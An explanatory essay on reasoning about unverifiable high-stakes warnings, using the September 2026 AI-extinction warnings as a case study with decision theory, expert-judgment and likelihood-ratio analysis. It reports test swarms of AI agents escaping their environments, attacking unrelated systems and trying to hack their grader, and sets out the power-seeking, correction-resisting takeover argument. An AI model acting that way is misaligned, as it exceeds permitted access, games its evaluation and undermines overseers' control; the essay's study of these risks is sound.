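# Acting on a high-stakes claim you cannot verify yourself

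## The decision a listener faces

People often have to act on a warning they cannot check. A patient takes a surgeon's word that an operation cannot wait, and a town council clears a valley because an engineer thinks the dam above it may fail. The claimant is whoever gives the warning, and the listener is the person or body that must decide how to respond. A claim is unverifiable for a listener who cannot check it in the time available, even if other people can check all or part of it. The patient and the council can at least consult past cases, since hospitals count deaths and dams have failed before. The decision is much harder when the claimant warns of something that has never happened, offers an argument that sounds strong, and says that everybody's life is at stake. In September 2026, a warning of this kind about artificial intelligence reached a mass audience.

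### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He also wrote in the thread that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

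That post contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is about what AI researchers believe, which anybody can test by asking them. The second is that the researchers are right. Confirmation of the first came less than an hour and a half later, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Other laboratory staff agreed in vaguer terms. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability for literal extinction but found the current pace "frankly terrifying".

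The heads of the companies followed on Saturday, September 12, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later; Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier"; and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening.

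Their warnings differed. Coxon spoke of possible extinction by about 2030, and Hubinger of extinction by about 2036. Amodei put a date on a different danger, a swarm of AI agents that could, in six to twelve months, take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives Musk's probability of "doom" as 10% to 20% and Amodei's as 10% to 25%, but doesn't define doom or give a deadline. The remedies differed too. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that Coxon's thread raised a temporary ban on improving capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training.

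These differences matter because evidence for one event may be only weak evidence for another. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) observes that showing AI could contribute to a major cyberattack does not establish how probable extinction is. He also asks reporters to keep Coxon's word "could", which people tend to drop when they repeat a warning as a date. Some commentators rejected the warning entirely. Hamiel (2026) called the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*.

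### The argument behind the warnings

The argument for AI catastrophe runs roughly as follows. AI systems are improving fast and now do part of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. This may continue until some system becomes superintelligent, meaning that it exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Developers do not know how to ensure that such a system pursues the goals they intend, which is called the alignment problem. A system with other goals would achieve almost any of them more easily if it had more computers, money and influence, and if nobody could switch it off, so it would have reason to seek power and resist correction. If it were capable enough, it would succeed, and people would permanently lose control or die. The last step is competition. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc,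 2026) reports Coxon's view that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

Each step has parts that anyone can see and parts that no one can:

| Step | Outsiders can observe | Only insiders can observe | Nobody can yet observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own development | What released models can do | Unreleased models; how much of the research AI really does | Whether the speed-up leads to superintelligence |
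| Developers cannot reliably set a system's goals | Incidents that companies disclose | Full logs and training runs | Whether today's methods would work on a far more capable system |
| A system with the wrong goals could overpower people | Attacks by present-day agents | Internal tests of dangerous abilities | How human defences would fare against superintelligence |
| Competition keeps anyone from stopping | Launches, stock-market plans, public statements | What executives say in private | What a company would do if it saw disaster coming |

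The public evidence includes actual incidents. Fortune reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed, within about a week of each other, that models under test had escaped the test environment and got into real computer systems without permission. By Amodei's account, a swarm of agents in the OpenAI case attacked targets that were unrelated to its task and that nobody had asked it to attack, and it tried to hack the program grading its performance. The swarm hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. The incident belongs in the second column of the table and his opinion in the last, and a listener can fully accept that the incident happened while still wondering whether he is right about the stronger swarm.

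### Three reasons a claim cannot be checked

Sometimes the evidence is public, but the listener lacks the expertise to judge it. Anyone can read a technical report on how a swarm of agents behaved, but most readers could not tell a sound analysis from a mistaken one presented confidently. With time and study, the listener could learn to judge the report, and a second expert with no stake in the answer would partly make up for the missing expertise.

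Lack of access is a different obstacle, and study cannot remove it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US President's council of science advisers, told the companies "I don't see what you see in the lab", in a post quoted in MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). A computer science professor who works outside the companies is in the same position when the model is unreleased. It helps when companies let outsiders in. The first step of Amodei's plan was to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that such evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by November.

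The third obstacle is that nobody can fully test the extinction claim before the event, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence and observed what it does. Hubinger knows far more than the public about Anthropic's models and the state of alignment research, and that knowledge surely bears on his estimate. But his "more than 10%" also covers events he cannot observe, so even access to the laboratory cannot turn it into a measurement.

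Davila Montenegro notes that researchers can still study the question by investigating mechanisms, testing components and collecting expert judgments. He asks forecasters to state their assumptions and the observations that would change their forecasts. He also warns against guessing a probability for each step and multiplying, since the steps may be linked. Suppose someone gives each of four steps a 50% chance and multiplies them to get about 6%. If the steps tend to hold or fail together, the chance that all four hold could be as high as 50%.

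A listener who is told "you can't check this" should ask why, because the remedy depends on the obstacle. An expert can help if the listener lacks the knowledge to judge the evidence, but not if the evidence is in a laboratory that neither of them can enter. Even with access to the laboratory, they can't confirm a prediction before the event.

### Terms for the decision

Four ideas do most of the work in reasoning about such warnings.

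A **credence** is the probability a person assigns to a claim, given what they know. If someone thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag of seven red and three black balls, their credence in rain is 70%. Hubinger's figure is a credence, and two well-informed people can have different credences in the same claim.

**Expected value** is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 10% chance of paying $1,000 and a 90% chance of paying nothing has an expected value of $100.

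An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Even a horrifying pandemic that killed half of humanity would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. Neither would the botnet damage that Amodei gave a date for, though at hundreds of billions of dollars it would be a disaster.

Decision theorists use **risk** for choices where the chooser knows the probabilities, and **ambiguity** for choices where the probabilities themselves are uncertain. Betting on red is a case of risk if a bag holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and of ambiguity if it holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. AI extinction is a case of considerable ambiguity, since there is no historical frequency to start from. Wolfe is honestly describing this ambiguity when he says he does not know his own probabilities.

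### Two ways to be wrong

A listener can ignore a true warning or obey a false one. The table gives each outcome an invented loss, on a scale where the catastrophe is 100 and the protective measure is 5. For now, the measure is assumed to always work.

| | The warning is true: catastrophe comes unless people act | The warning is false: no catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 5 (the price of protection) | 5 (the same price, for nothing) |
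| **Do not act** | 100 (the catastrophe) | 0 |

The column headings need careful definition. In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a throw of dice, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is right that a bare "10%" doesn't specify what they will do. It might mean 10% if everyone carries on as now, or 10% after allowing for the efforts people will probably make. To decide, a listener needs the first number and an estimate of how much the proposed measure would lower it.

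Obeying a false warning does harm, which is why the upper right cell holds a 5. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so people would die because of a needless delay. His own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei also concedes, as quoted by Berkowitz, that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made that his main objection to a moratorium.

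With these numbers, acting has a cost of 5 whether or not the warning is true, and not acting has an expected cost of 100 multiplied by the probability that it is true. The two are equal when that probability is 5%. At Hubinger's 10%, not acting has an expected cost of 10, so acting is better. At 1%, the expected cost is 1, so not acting is better. Hamiel gives no figure, but by "preposterous" he presumably means a probability well below 5%, so he and Hubinger could agree on every cost in the table and still disagree about whether to act.

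If protection prevents the catastrophe only half the time, instead of always, then at a credence of 10% the expected loss from acting is 10, made up of 5 for the measure and another 5 for the remaining 5% chance of losing 100. The expected loss from not acting is also 10. A listener who was fairly sure about acting now has no reason to prefer either course, although the danger is the same. Arguments over whether a slowdown would work, for instance whether China would join it, therefore bear on the decision as directly as arguments over whether AI is dangerous.

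The calculation is only as sound as the stakes and probabilities put into it, and the figure of 100 is the weakest number in the table. Many people would say that extinction is far more than twenty times as bad as a slowdown. But if the loss is 100 million on the same scale, a fully effective measure is worth taking by this calculation at any probability above one in twenty million, a threshold that almost any frightening story would meet.

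### Why not deciding is a decision

A listener who wants to wait for proof can suspend belief, as Wolfe did when he declined to give a number for extinction, but waiting has the same practical effect as rejecting the warning. Companies keep training models in the meantime, and the outcome comes from the bottom row of the table in both cases. The House of Representatives faced a small version of this in September, when members were urging Johnson to keep it in session to deal with AI. Going home on schedule would have required no vote on AI, but it would still have determined what Congress did about AI that month.

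Waiting can be the right choice if it has a purpose. For example, a listener might put off a decision until an evaluator reports in March, knowing which findings would change the plan. The listener gains information but stays exposed to the risk for a few more months. This works only for the parts of the argument that somebody can observe. For the rest, proof would arrive only with the catastrophe, so a listener who insists on proof would never act in time.

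### What different listeners can do

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not answered the essential question of what people are supposed to do. No single answer would fit everyone who read his posts.

Even a private person who fully shares Hubinger's credence can do only modest things in response, such as voting, writing to a legislator, talking to other people, and choosing where to work. Coxon chose to leave the industry. Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that he would give up all his equity in the company for a 1% better chance that humanity survives, but no such trade is available. One person's effort changes the odds by an amount too small to measure, and usually requires little more than time and worry.

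A donor can fund work that a private person cannot, such as alignment research, independent testing or policy work. Donors can also start small and stop the following year if the results disappoint. If the warning is false, the main loss is what the money would have done elsewhere, which may be substantial when the alternative is a health charity with measured results.

Only governments can compel others to act. A legislature can order all companies to admit evaluators, which deals with access for everyone at once, and it can bind rivals who would each refuse to slow down alone. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but he wrote that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, and the last step he proposes is an agreement between states. This power also makes a government's mistakes the largest,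 whether it acts on a false warning or ignores a true one. A government that acts on a false warning burdens millions of people, many of whom never believed it, while a donor who does so wastes only their own money.

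## Judging the person who makes the claim

A voter, a donor and a legislature must all judge how likely a warning is to be true before they can weigh the price of protection against the loss from a catastrophe. For the parts of the warning they cannot examine, they have to base much of that judgment on what they know about the person making it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. The layperson can try to settle the question alone, which is unpromising because training gives the experts a large advantage, or try to work out which expert is more reliable. The philosopher Alvin Goldman and his successors took the second approach.

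### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion of their own to go by. The novice can still look at five things:

- the arguments each expert gives
- whether other experts agree
- how qualified judges rate the two, including through degrees and posts
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

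Goldman separates esoteric statements, whose truth only specialists can judge, from exoteric ones, which anyone can check. Most of an expert's premises are esoteric, so the expert's arguments are of limited help to a novice. But if a novice watches two experts debate, and one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that a practised debater can fake this.

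A novice can assess part of the dispute over OpenAI's escaped agents. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to that incident. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complains that this answer took no inside knowledge. Ball also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who replied that OpenAI's engineers had turned off the usual safeguards, accidentally left a route to the internet, and could have switched the model off if they had been paying attention. Anybody can see that this reply weakens the incident as proof of AI beyond control, but it doesn't settle whether operators could switch off a far more capable system.

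People rely on credentials for more than they can show. Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" to ignore the experts' own warnings. One of those experts is Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. On Goldman's account, a credential shows that established authorities found someone competent in the methods and basic facts of a field. Hinton's prize is good evidence that he understands how neural networks learn, which bears on whether developers can set a system's goals. It is much weaker evidence that he can predict how companies will compete or how well human defences would hold up. No authority can certify anyone in forecasting superintelligence, because the subject has no settled facts on which to test a candidate.

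Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction that a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only astronomers can judge it today, but anyone there on that day can check it, and a person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. The extinction claim can't be tested this way in time to be useful, but smaller predictions by the same people can. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies let safety slide. Nine years later Coxon resigned over roughly that. Amodei deserves some credit for the prediction, but he went on to found one of the racing companies, and it is easier to foresee how companies will behave than how a superintelligence would. It is also only one prediction, chosen by a sympathetic writer. A fair test would need every dated forecast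 Amodei has made, including the failures.

### What a warning costs the person who gives it

Interests matter most when the claimant gains by being believed. Economists call messages cheap talk when they take no money or effort to send and nobody can verify them. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows how much such messages can convey when an informed sender and an uninformed receiver want somewhat different things.

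Suppose an expert knows how dangerous a technology is on a scale from 0 to 100, where every level is equally likely beforehand. A government wants to match its caution to the danger, but the expert wants 10 points more caution than that. If the government took the expert's figures literally, the expert would add 10 to each, and if the government learned to subtract 10, the expert would add 20, so exact figures would be useless. The government can still learn something from a vaguer message. Suppose the expert says "low" for any danger below 30 and "high" for anything above it, and the government responds with the middle of the range, 15 or 65. An expert who sees a danger of 20 wants caution of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so the expert has no reason to exaggerate. If the expert wanted 25 extra points or more, the government could learn nothing even from vague messages.

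Crawford and Sobel proved the general form of this result, in which the sender in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. The lecture notes on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes: the sender can reveal everything when both sides want the same thing, but the message carries no information when one side's gain is always the other's loss. If Hubinger wants more caution than his listeners do, they should probably take his "more than 10%" to mean "high" and not rely on the exact figure.

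*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to verifiable disclosure, where speakers can withhold facts but cannot lie. A company's account of an incident is close to verifiable disclosure if outsiders can compare it with the logs. A forecast of extinction is close to cheap talk, because no one can prove the forecaster wrong beforehand.

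A claimant can also make a warning more credible by giving something up, if the loss would deter someone who did not believe the warning more than someone who did. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Someone who thought the danger was invented would be unlikely to do that. A press statement is weaker evidence of belief because it takes little effort and a company might issue one for many reasons.

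Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure. Alexander says he likely gave up millions of dollars, but Bode (2026) notes in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Technology companies commonly make new staff wait a year for their first shares, so he may have given up only future wealth. He also gained an enormous audience, which some people would pay to have.

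A warning that someone gave before having a stake is good evidence for a similar reason. Alexander points to a 62-page record of a conversation on October 27, 2013, in which Amodei discussed strategy on AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and Amodei had no job in technology, so he can't have been trying to raise the value of his company. But early warnings tend to be the least informed as well as the least self-interested. In 2013 nobody had a system like today's to study, and Amodei was relying on argument alone.

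### Putting numbers on trust

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener starts with a credence of 1%, which corresponds to the claim being true in 100 of 10,000 similar cases. If one kind of claimant gives a warning in 50% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones, the likelihood ratio is 10. Such claimants would give 50 true warnings and 495 false ones, so a listener who hears one should have a credence of 50 in 545, or about 9%.

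Another claimant would issue the warning almost regardless of whether it was true, in 99% of true cases and 90% of false ones, a ratio of 1.1. The listener would hear 99 true warnings and 8,910 false ones, so the credence is about 1.1%. If a fully effective measure is worth taking only when the credence is above 5%, as in the earlier example, the listener should act on the first claimant's warning but not on the second's, even if the two are worded identically.

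A sacrifice can show that someone is sincere without being strong evidence that his claim is true. Suppose a resignation proves that a researcher believes what he says. If people in his position come to believe it in 60% of cases when the danger is real and in 30% when it isn't, the ratio between the two is only 2, and a credence of 1% rises to about 2%. For a ratio of 10, the listener needs some reason to think that such people are usually right about dangers of this kind, and nobody can measure that for AI extinction. The ratios will be guesses, but guessing them at least makes the listener ask how likely this person would be to say the same thing if it were false.

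### When many endorsers count as one

Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement multiplies the first expert's ratio by the probability that the second agrees with the first when the claim is true, divided by the probability that they agree when it is false. If the first expert's ratio is 10, the agreement raises it to 100 only when this fraction is also 10. A guru's blind follower always agrees, so the fraction is 1 and the follower adds nothing, even if the guru is very reliable. The same is true of someone who copies the guru only 80% of the time, provided they are just as likely to copy a mistake as a truth.

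| The second endorser | Combined ratio | Credence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first, right or wrong | 10 | about 9% |
| Is twice as likely to agree when the first is right | 20 | about 17% |
| Reached the view independently and is just as reliable | 100 | about 50% |

The value of a second person's agreement depends on whether they would have dissented if the first person had been wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may have separate evidence, like another eyewitness, or may have looked for flaws in the first person's reasons and found none that held up. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after Amodei's essay appeared, which gave him time to read it but hardly enough to test it. His earlier estimate of 10% to 20% is better evidence than his endorsement, to the extent that he formed the estimate independently.

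Josh Marshall, who founded the news site Talking Points Memo, ran into this problem in October 2026. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* he had complained that one circle of rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists keeps turning up among both the people building AI and those sounding the alarm. A friend replied that the danger might still be real and sent him a report by the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US government. Marshall writes in *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* that he found its recommendations sensible, but that its notes led "overwhelmingly" back to the same people, among them Yudkowsky and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. He calls this a garbage-in, garbage-out problem. Bostrom, RAND and a worried engineer may therefore not count as three independent sources.

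Marshall's complaint is fair but limited. Footnotes show where RAND's researchers found their ideas, but they don't show how hard the researchers tested them. Their agreement is some evidence if they looked for errors and would have reported any. For years few people outside that circle wrote about human extinction at any length, so almost any report on the subject would cite its members. Dependence between sources is a reason to count them once rather than disregard them. Marshall says he doesn't know who the reliable narrators are, and he does not claim that the danger is unreal.

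### The dispute over the companies' motives

Critics of the September warnings suspect several motives. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, thinks that talk of extinction advertises the technology's power. Ball makes the same point and adds, following the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, that such talk may draw attention away from present harms such as fraud and deepfakes, whether or not anyone intends it to. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, accuses the companies of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage.

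Alexander replies that all these stories are "clearly false". If people gave these warnings for money, those with no money at stake should be less worried, and he finds that they aren't. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for their work on deep learning, turned to activism in 2023, and more than half of the mostly academic researchers in a 2024 survey put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. People who quit the companies continue to give warnings, and the executives were worried before they had companies to promote. Alexander also thinks such a plot would be incredibly dumb. It would certainly be an odd way to advertise a product, because it invites legislators to ban it, though this objection is weaker if executives expect legislators to do nothing.

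Alexander's evidence is strong against the idea that the companies made the danger up to sell shares. It is weaker against the idea that his witnesses believe in the danger because they share an outlook. He treats Hinton as unaffiliated, although Hinton worked at Google until 2023, and two of his other witnesses, Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI. People who leave a company no longer depend on its salary, but they keep the friends and assumptions they had there. Bengio and the academics are better witnesses on this point, though they may also have picked up the outlook from reading Bostrom.

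Alexander's reply also doesn't address Ball's main complaint, because Ball does not allege a plot and believes that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand, and that its leaders now seem to believe the myth themselves. Forfeiting equity would not refute that, since it shows only sincerity. But Ball's account doesn't show that the warning is false either. If he is right, people in the industry would come to fear their own creations whether or not these were dangerous, which moves the likelihood ratio of their testimony towards 1 and leaves the listener near their starting credence.

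Regulatory capture does not require insincerity, because an executive can sincerely fear a catastrophe and also sincerely prefer a remedy that suits his company. Krasodomski (2026), writing for the think tank Chatham House in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, argues that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. The listener can therefore judge the warning and the remedy separately. Anthropic would benefit from a rule that let only a few large licensed companies train large models, even if there were no danger. Its support for a rule that let outsiders halt its own training would be more persuasive, because such a rule would seriously hurt the company.

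Distrust of the companies is also a weak reason to do nothing. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, says that nobody can really trust anything these "self-interested billionaires" say, and demands strict regulation for that reason.

### Scrutinising those who reassure

Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, is not worried about extinction, and Alexander observes that he runs a $3 billion AI company. Financial interests more often lead people to reassure than to raise alarm. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A company that calls its own product dangerous goes against this pattern, which makes the warning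 more credible to the extent that alarm doesn't help the company's sales.

Reassurance can also be weak evidence, because a speaker may offer it whether or not it is true. Suppose a listener who thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is unsafe hears an industry spokesman say it is safe. If the spokesman would say so 95% of the time when it is safe and 90% of the time when it is not, the listener's estimate should fall only to about 9.5%.

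Critics without shares in AI may have other reasons to play the danger down. Bode calls the press's obsession with doomsday a misdirection from the failure of public regulators, and Ball wants urgent laws against fraud and deepfakes. These are good causes, but they compete with extinction for attention, so both writers would probably want less coverage of extinction however large the risk was. The listener should weigh their arguments, which may be sound, but their dismissal of the danger adds little evidence beyond those arguments.

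A listener who discounts Amodei's warning because he runs an AI company should also discount his forecast that AI will soon cure most major diseases, which made delay look so harmful. Ball discounts a similar forecast from Demis Hassabis, saying that his talk of eliminating all disease in a decade or so leaves actual drug developers staring into the distance.

Sometimes every available expert has something to gain, so checking for interests doesn't help the listener choose among them. Guerrero suspects in *Living with Ignorance* that this is usually the case. The listener then has to rely on what each expert has lost by making the claim, what they said before they had a stake, and which of their statements someone else can check.

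### Warners whom people ignored

*Warnings* (2017), by the former White House counterterrorism official Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, is about the mistake of ignoring experts who accurately predict disasters. Clarke and Eddy call these experts Cassandras. In *Cultivating Cassandras*, an essay for The Pennsylvania Gazette, Clarke describes Ivor van Heerden, who modelled storm surges at Louisiana State University and concluded before Hurricane Katrina that the New Orleans levees could not withstand a storm that strong. Another Cassandra was a Boston accountant who warned that Bernard Madoff's investment fund would collapse.

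From such cases Clarke and Eddy built the Cassandra coefficient. It has 24 factors (Garber 2017, reviewing *Warnings*), which Clarke told Big Think fall under four headings: the warner, the decision maker, the issue and the critics. The factors include whether the event has happened before, whether responsibility is so spread out that no official takes it on, whether officials understand the data, and whether the warner is off-putting or speaks up before the data are complete. The analyst weighs the factors by judgment, not by a formula. Clarke and Eddy apply the coefficient to seven possible future disasters, including AI.

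Clarke and his co-author chose historical cases in which the warning came true. Shelf Awareness' review (2017) describes seven studies of "accurate visions of looming disasters", and Clarke says his interest began with investigations that turned up an ignored expert after the event. Nobody investigates a disaster that didn't happen, so this way of choosing cases leaves out false warnings. Ralph Gonzalez, a reader of Clarke's essay, pointed out that he could start a blog for every major city in the world, predict an economic collapse in each, and be right about a few without deserving any credit. Bayesian Investor (2018), a blogger who reviewed the book, thought the pair were better than average at picking warnings to investigate but was not convinced that they had explained how they did it.

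Suppose 1,000 experts each warn of a different disaster and 10 of them are right. Officials ignore all 10, along with 900 of the 990 who are wrong. Only 10 of the 910 ignored warnings were correct, or about 1.1%, compared with 1% of all the warnings, so being ignored is almost no evidence that a warning is correct. Someone who studied only the disasters would miss this, because they would see only that officials had ignored every correct warning. Many of the 24 factors have the same weakness, because they explain why people fail to listen but apply about as well to cranks. They are still useful as a check on the listener, since "it has never happened before" is a poor reason to dismiss a warning about something that could happen only once.

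One of Clarke's observations helps to tell a Cassandra from a crank. He said at an event covered by MIT News that real Cassandras hand their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong. Van Heerden could do this with a storm-surge model, which another engineer could run, but Coxon and Hubinger can do it only for the parts of their case that outsiders can examine.

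## How far a persuasive argument should move you

A listener who has judged Coxon and Hubinger as witnesses still has to deal with their argument, and may well find it convincing. That is evidence for the argument only if true arguments convince the listener more often than false ones do, which is normally the case but not in some subjects.

### When being convinced means little

Scott Alexander, who defended the September warnings against the charge of a corporate plot, describes experiencing this himself in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young he read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrites ancient history, and found it so persuasive that he hardly wanted to look at the other side. The rebuttals then persuaded him completely, as did the replies to the rebuttals, and he switched sides several more times. He stopped after reading other cranks, some of whom argued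 almost as well as Velikovsky, because their theories contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the sinking of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the archaeology professors. If someone now brings him a brilliant new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

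Suppose a reader meets 100 theories about ancient history, of which 10 are true, and finds 9 of those 10 convincing. What that is worth depends on the 90 false ones:

| False theories that also convince the reader | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a convincing theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| 81 of 90 | 1 | 10% |
| 27 of 90 | 3 | 25% |
| 9 of 90 | 9 | 50% |

In the top row, a convincing theory is no more likely to be true than any other. Alexander advises people in this position to keep their prior, the credence they held before hearing the argument. Few people know which row they are in, but they can get a rough idea as he did, by reading theories that contradict one another and seeing how many convince them. Someone convinced by five such theories has been wrong at least four times.

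A reader can test this with the debate about AI. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) argues that each generation of GPT models has been more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He replied at length in November. If a reader agrees with whichever of them they read last, their agreement is better evidence that they are easily persuaded than that either writer is right about AI.

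Even that reader can check some of it, though. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would keep failing at simple arithmetic, and GPT-4 soon proved him wrong. That supports Alexander's view of how fast AI improves, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would turn on people.

Alexander doesn't apply his own rule to AI. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. This is consistent with his rule, which applies only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. His example doesn't much help someone who knows as little about AI as he knew about the Bronze Age.

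### What a refusal costs

Someone who ignores every clever argument also ignores the correct ones. A New Orleans official who did this would have dismissed van Heerden along with the cranks. Alexander accepts this drawback. He thinks people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

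Refusing to be persuaded made sense in his own case because he could defer to professors who had spent decades on the evidence, and because a mistake about the Bronze Age would have done him no harm. He also gives the example of doctors, who are right to ignore exciting new studies, many of which are false, because institutions exist to repeat the studies and sift the results. Someone who hears that AI may kill everyone has no such institution to wait for, the professors disagree, and a mistake could be fatal.

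In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price states a simple safety rule that he thinks well-qualified commentators on AI often overlook: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The rule limits what a listener can achieve by refusing to be moved by arguments, because the listener still has a starting credence above zero. In the earlier example, a credence of 1% in a loss of 100 gave an expected loss of 1, so the protective measure was not worth its cost of 5. If the catastrophe counts as 1,000 instead, the expected loss is 10 and the measure is worth taking, even though the listener has not accepted any of the arguments.

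You can reasonably ignore arguments on a subject where you have repeatedly been misled, if competent people have settled the matter and the stakes are low. Otherwise, you need some way to give an argument some weight without fully accepting it.

### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide one. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so the probability of X is the probability that X and A both happen, plus the probability that X happens without A. The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives

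P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where the upright bar means "given". An expert who calculates a risk supplies only P(X|A), the risk if the calculation is sound. The listener has to supply the rest.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. A listener might think an argument for that figure is 20% likely to be sound, and put the risk at 1% if it isn't. In 1,000 such cases, we would expect 100 catastrophes among the 200 where the argument is sound and 8 among the 800 where it isn't. The listener should then put the overall risk at 10.8%, despite thinking the argument is probably wrong. Irving's 50% presumably already allows for some doubts about his own reasoning, so a listener should discount it only for mistakes he would have missed.

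The same formula raises a very low estimate. Suppose an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance, the calculation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious error, and the risk is 1% if it does. The overall risk is then one thousandth of 1%, or about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the expert's figure. Ord and colleagues assume a risk of only one in a thousand if the argument fails, and they still get just over one in a million.

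In the warning, 10 of the 10.8 points come from the chance that the argument is sound, so the listener should focus on testing the argument. In the reassurance, nearly all the risk comes from the chance of a mistake, so the expert has no reason to refine an estimate of one in a billion to one in two billion.

### How often scientific arguments fail

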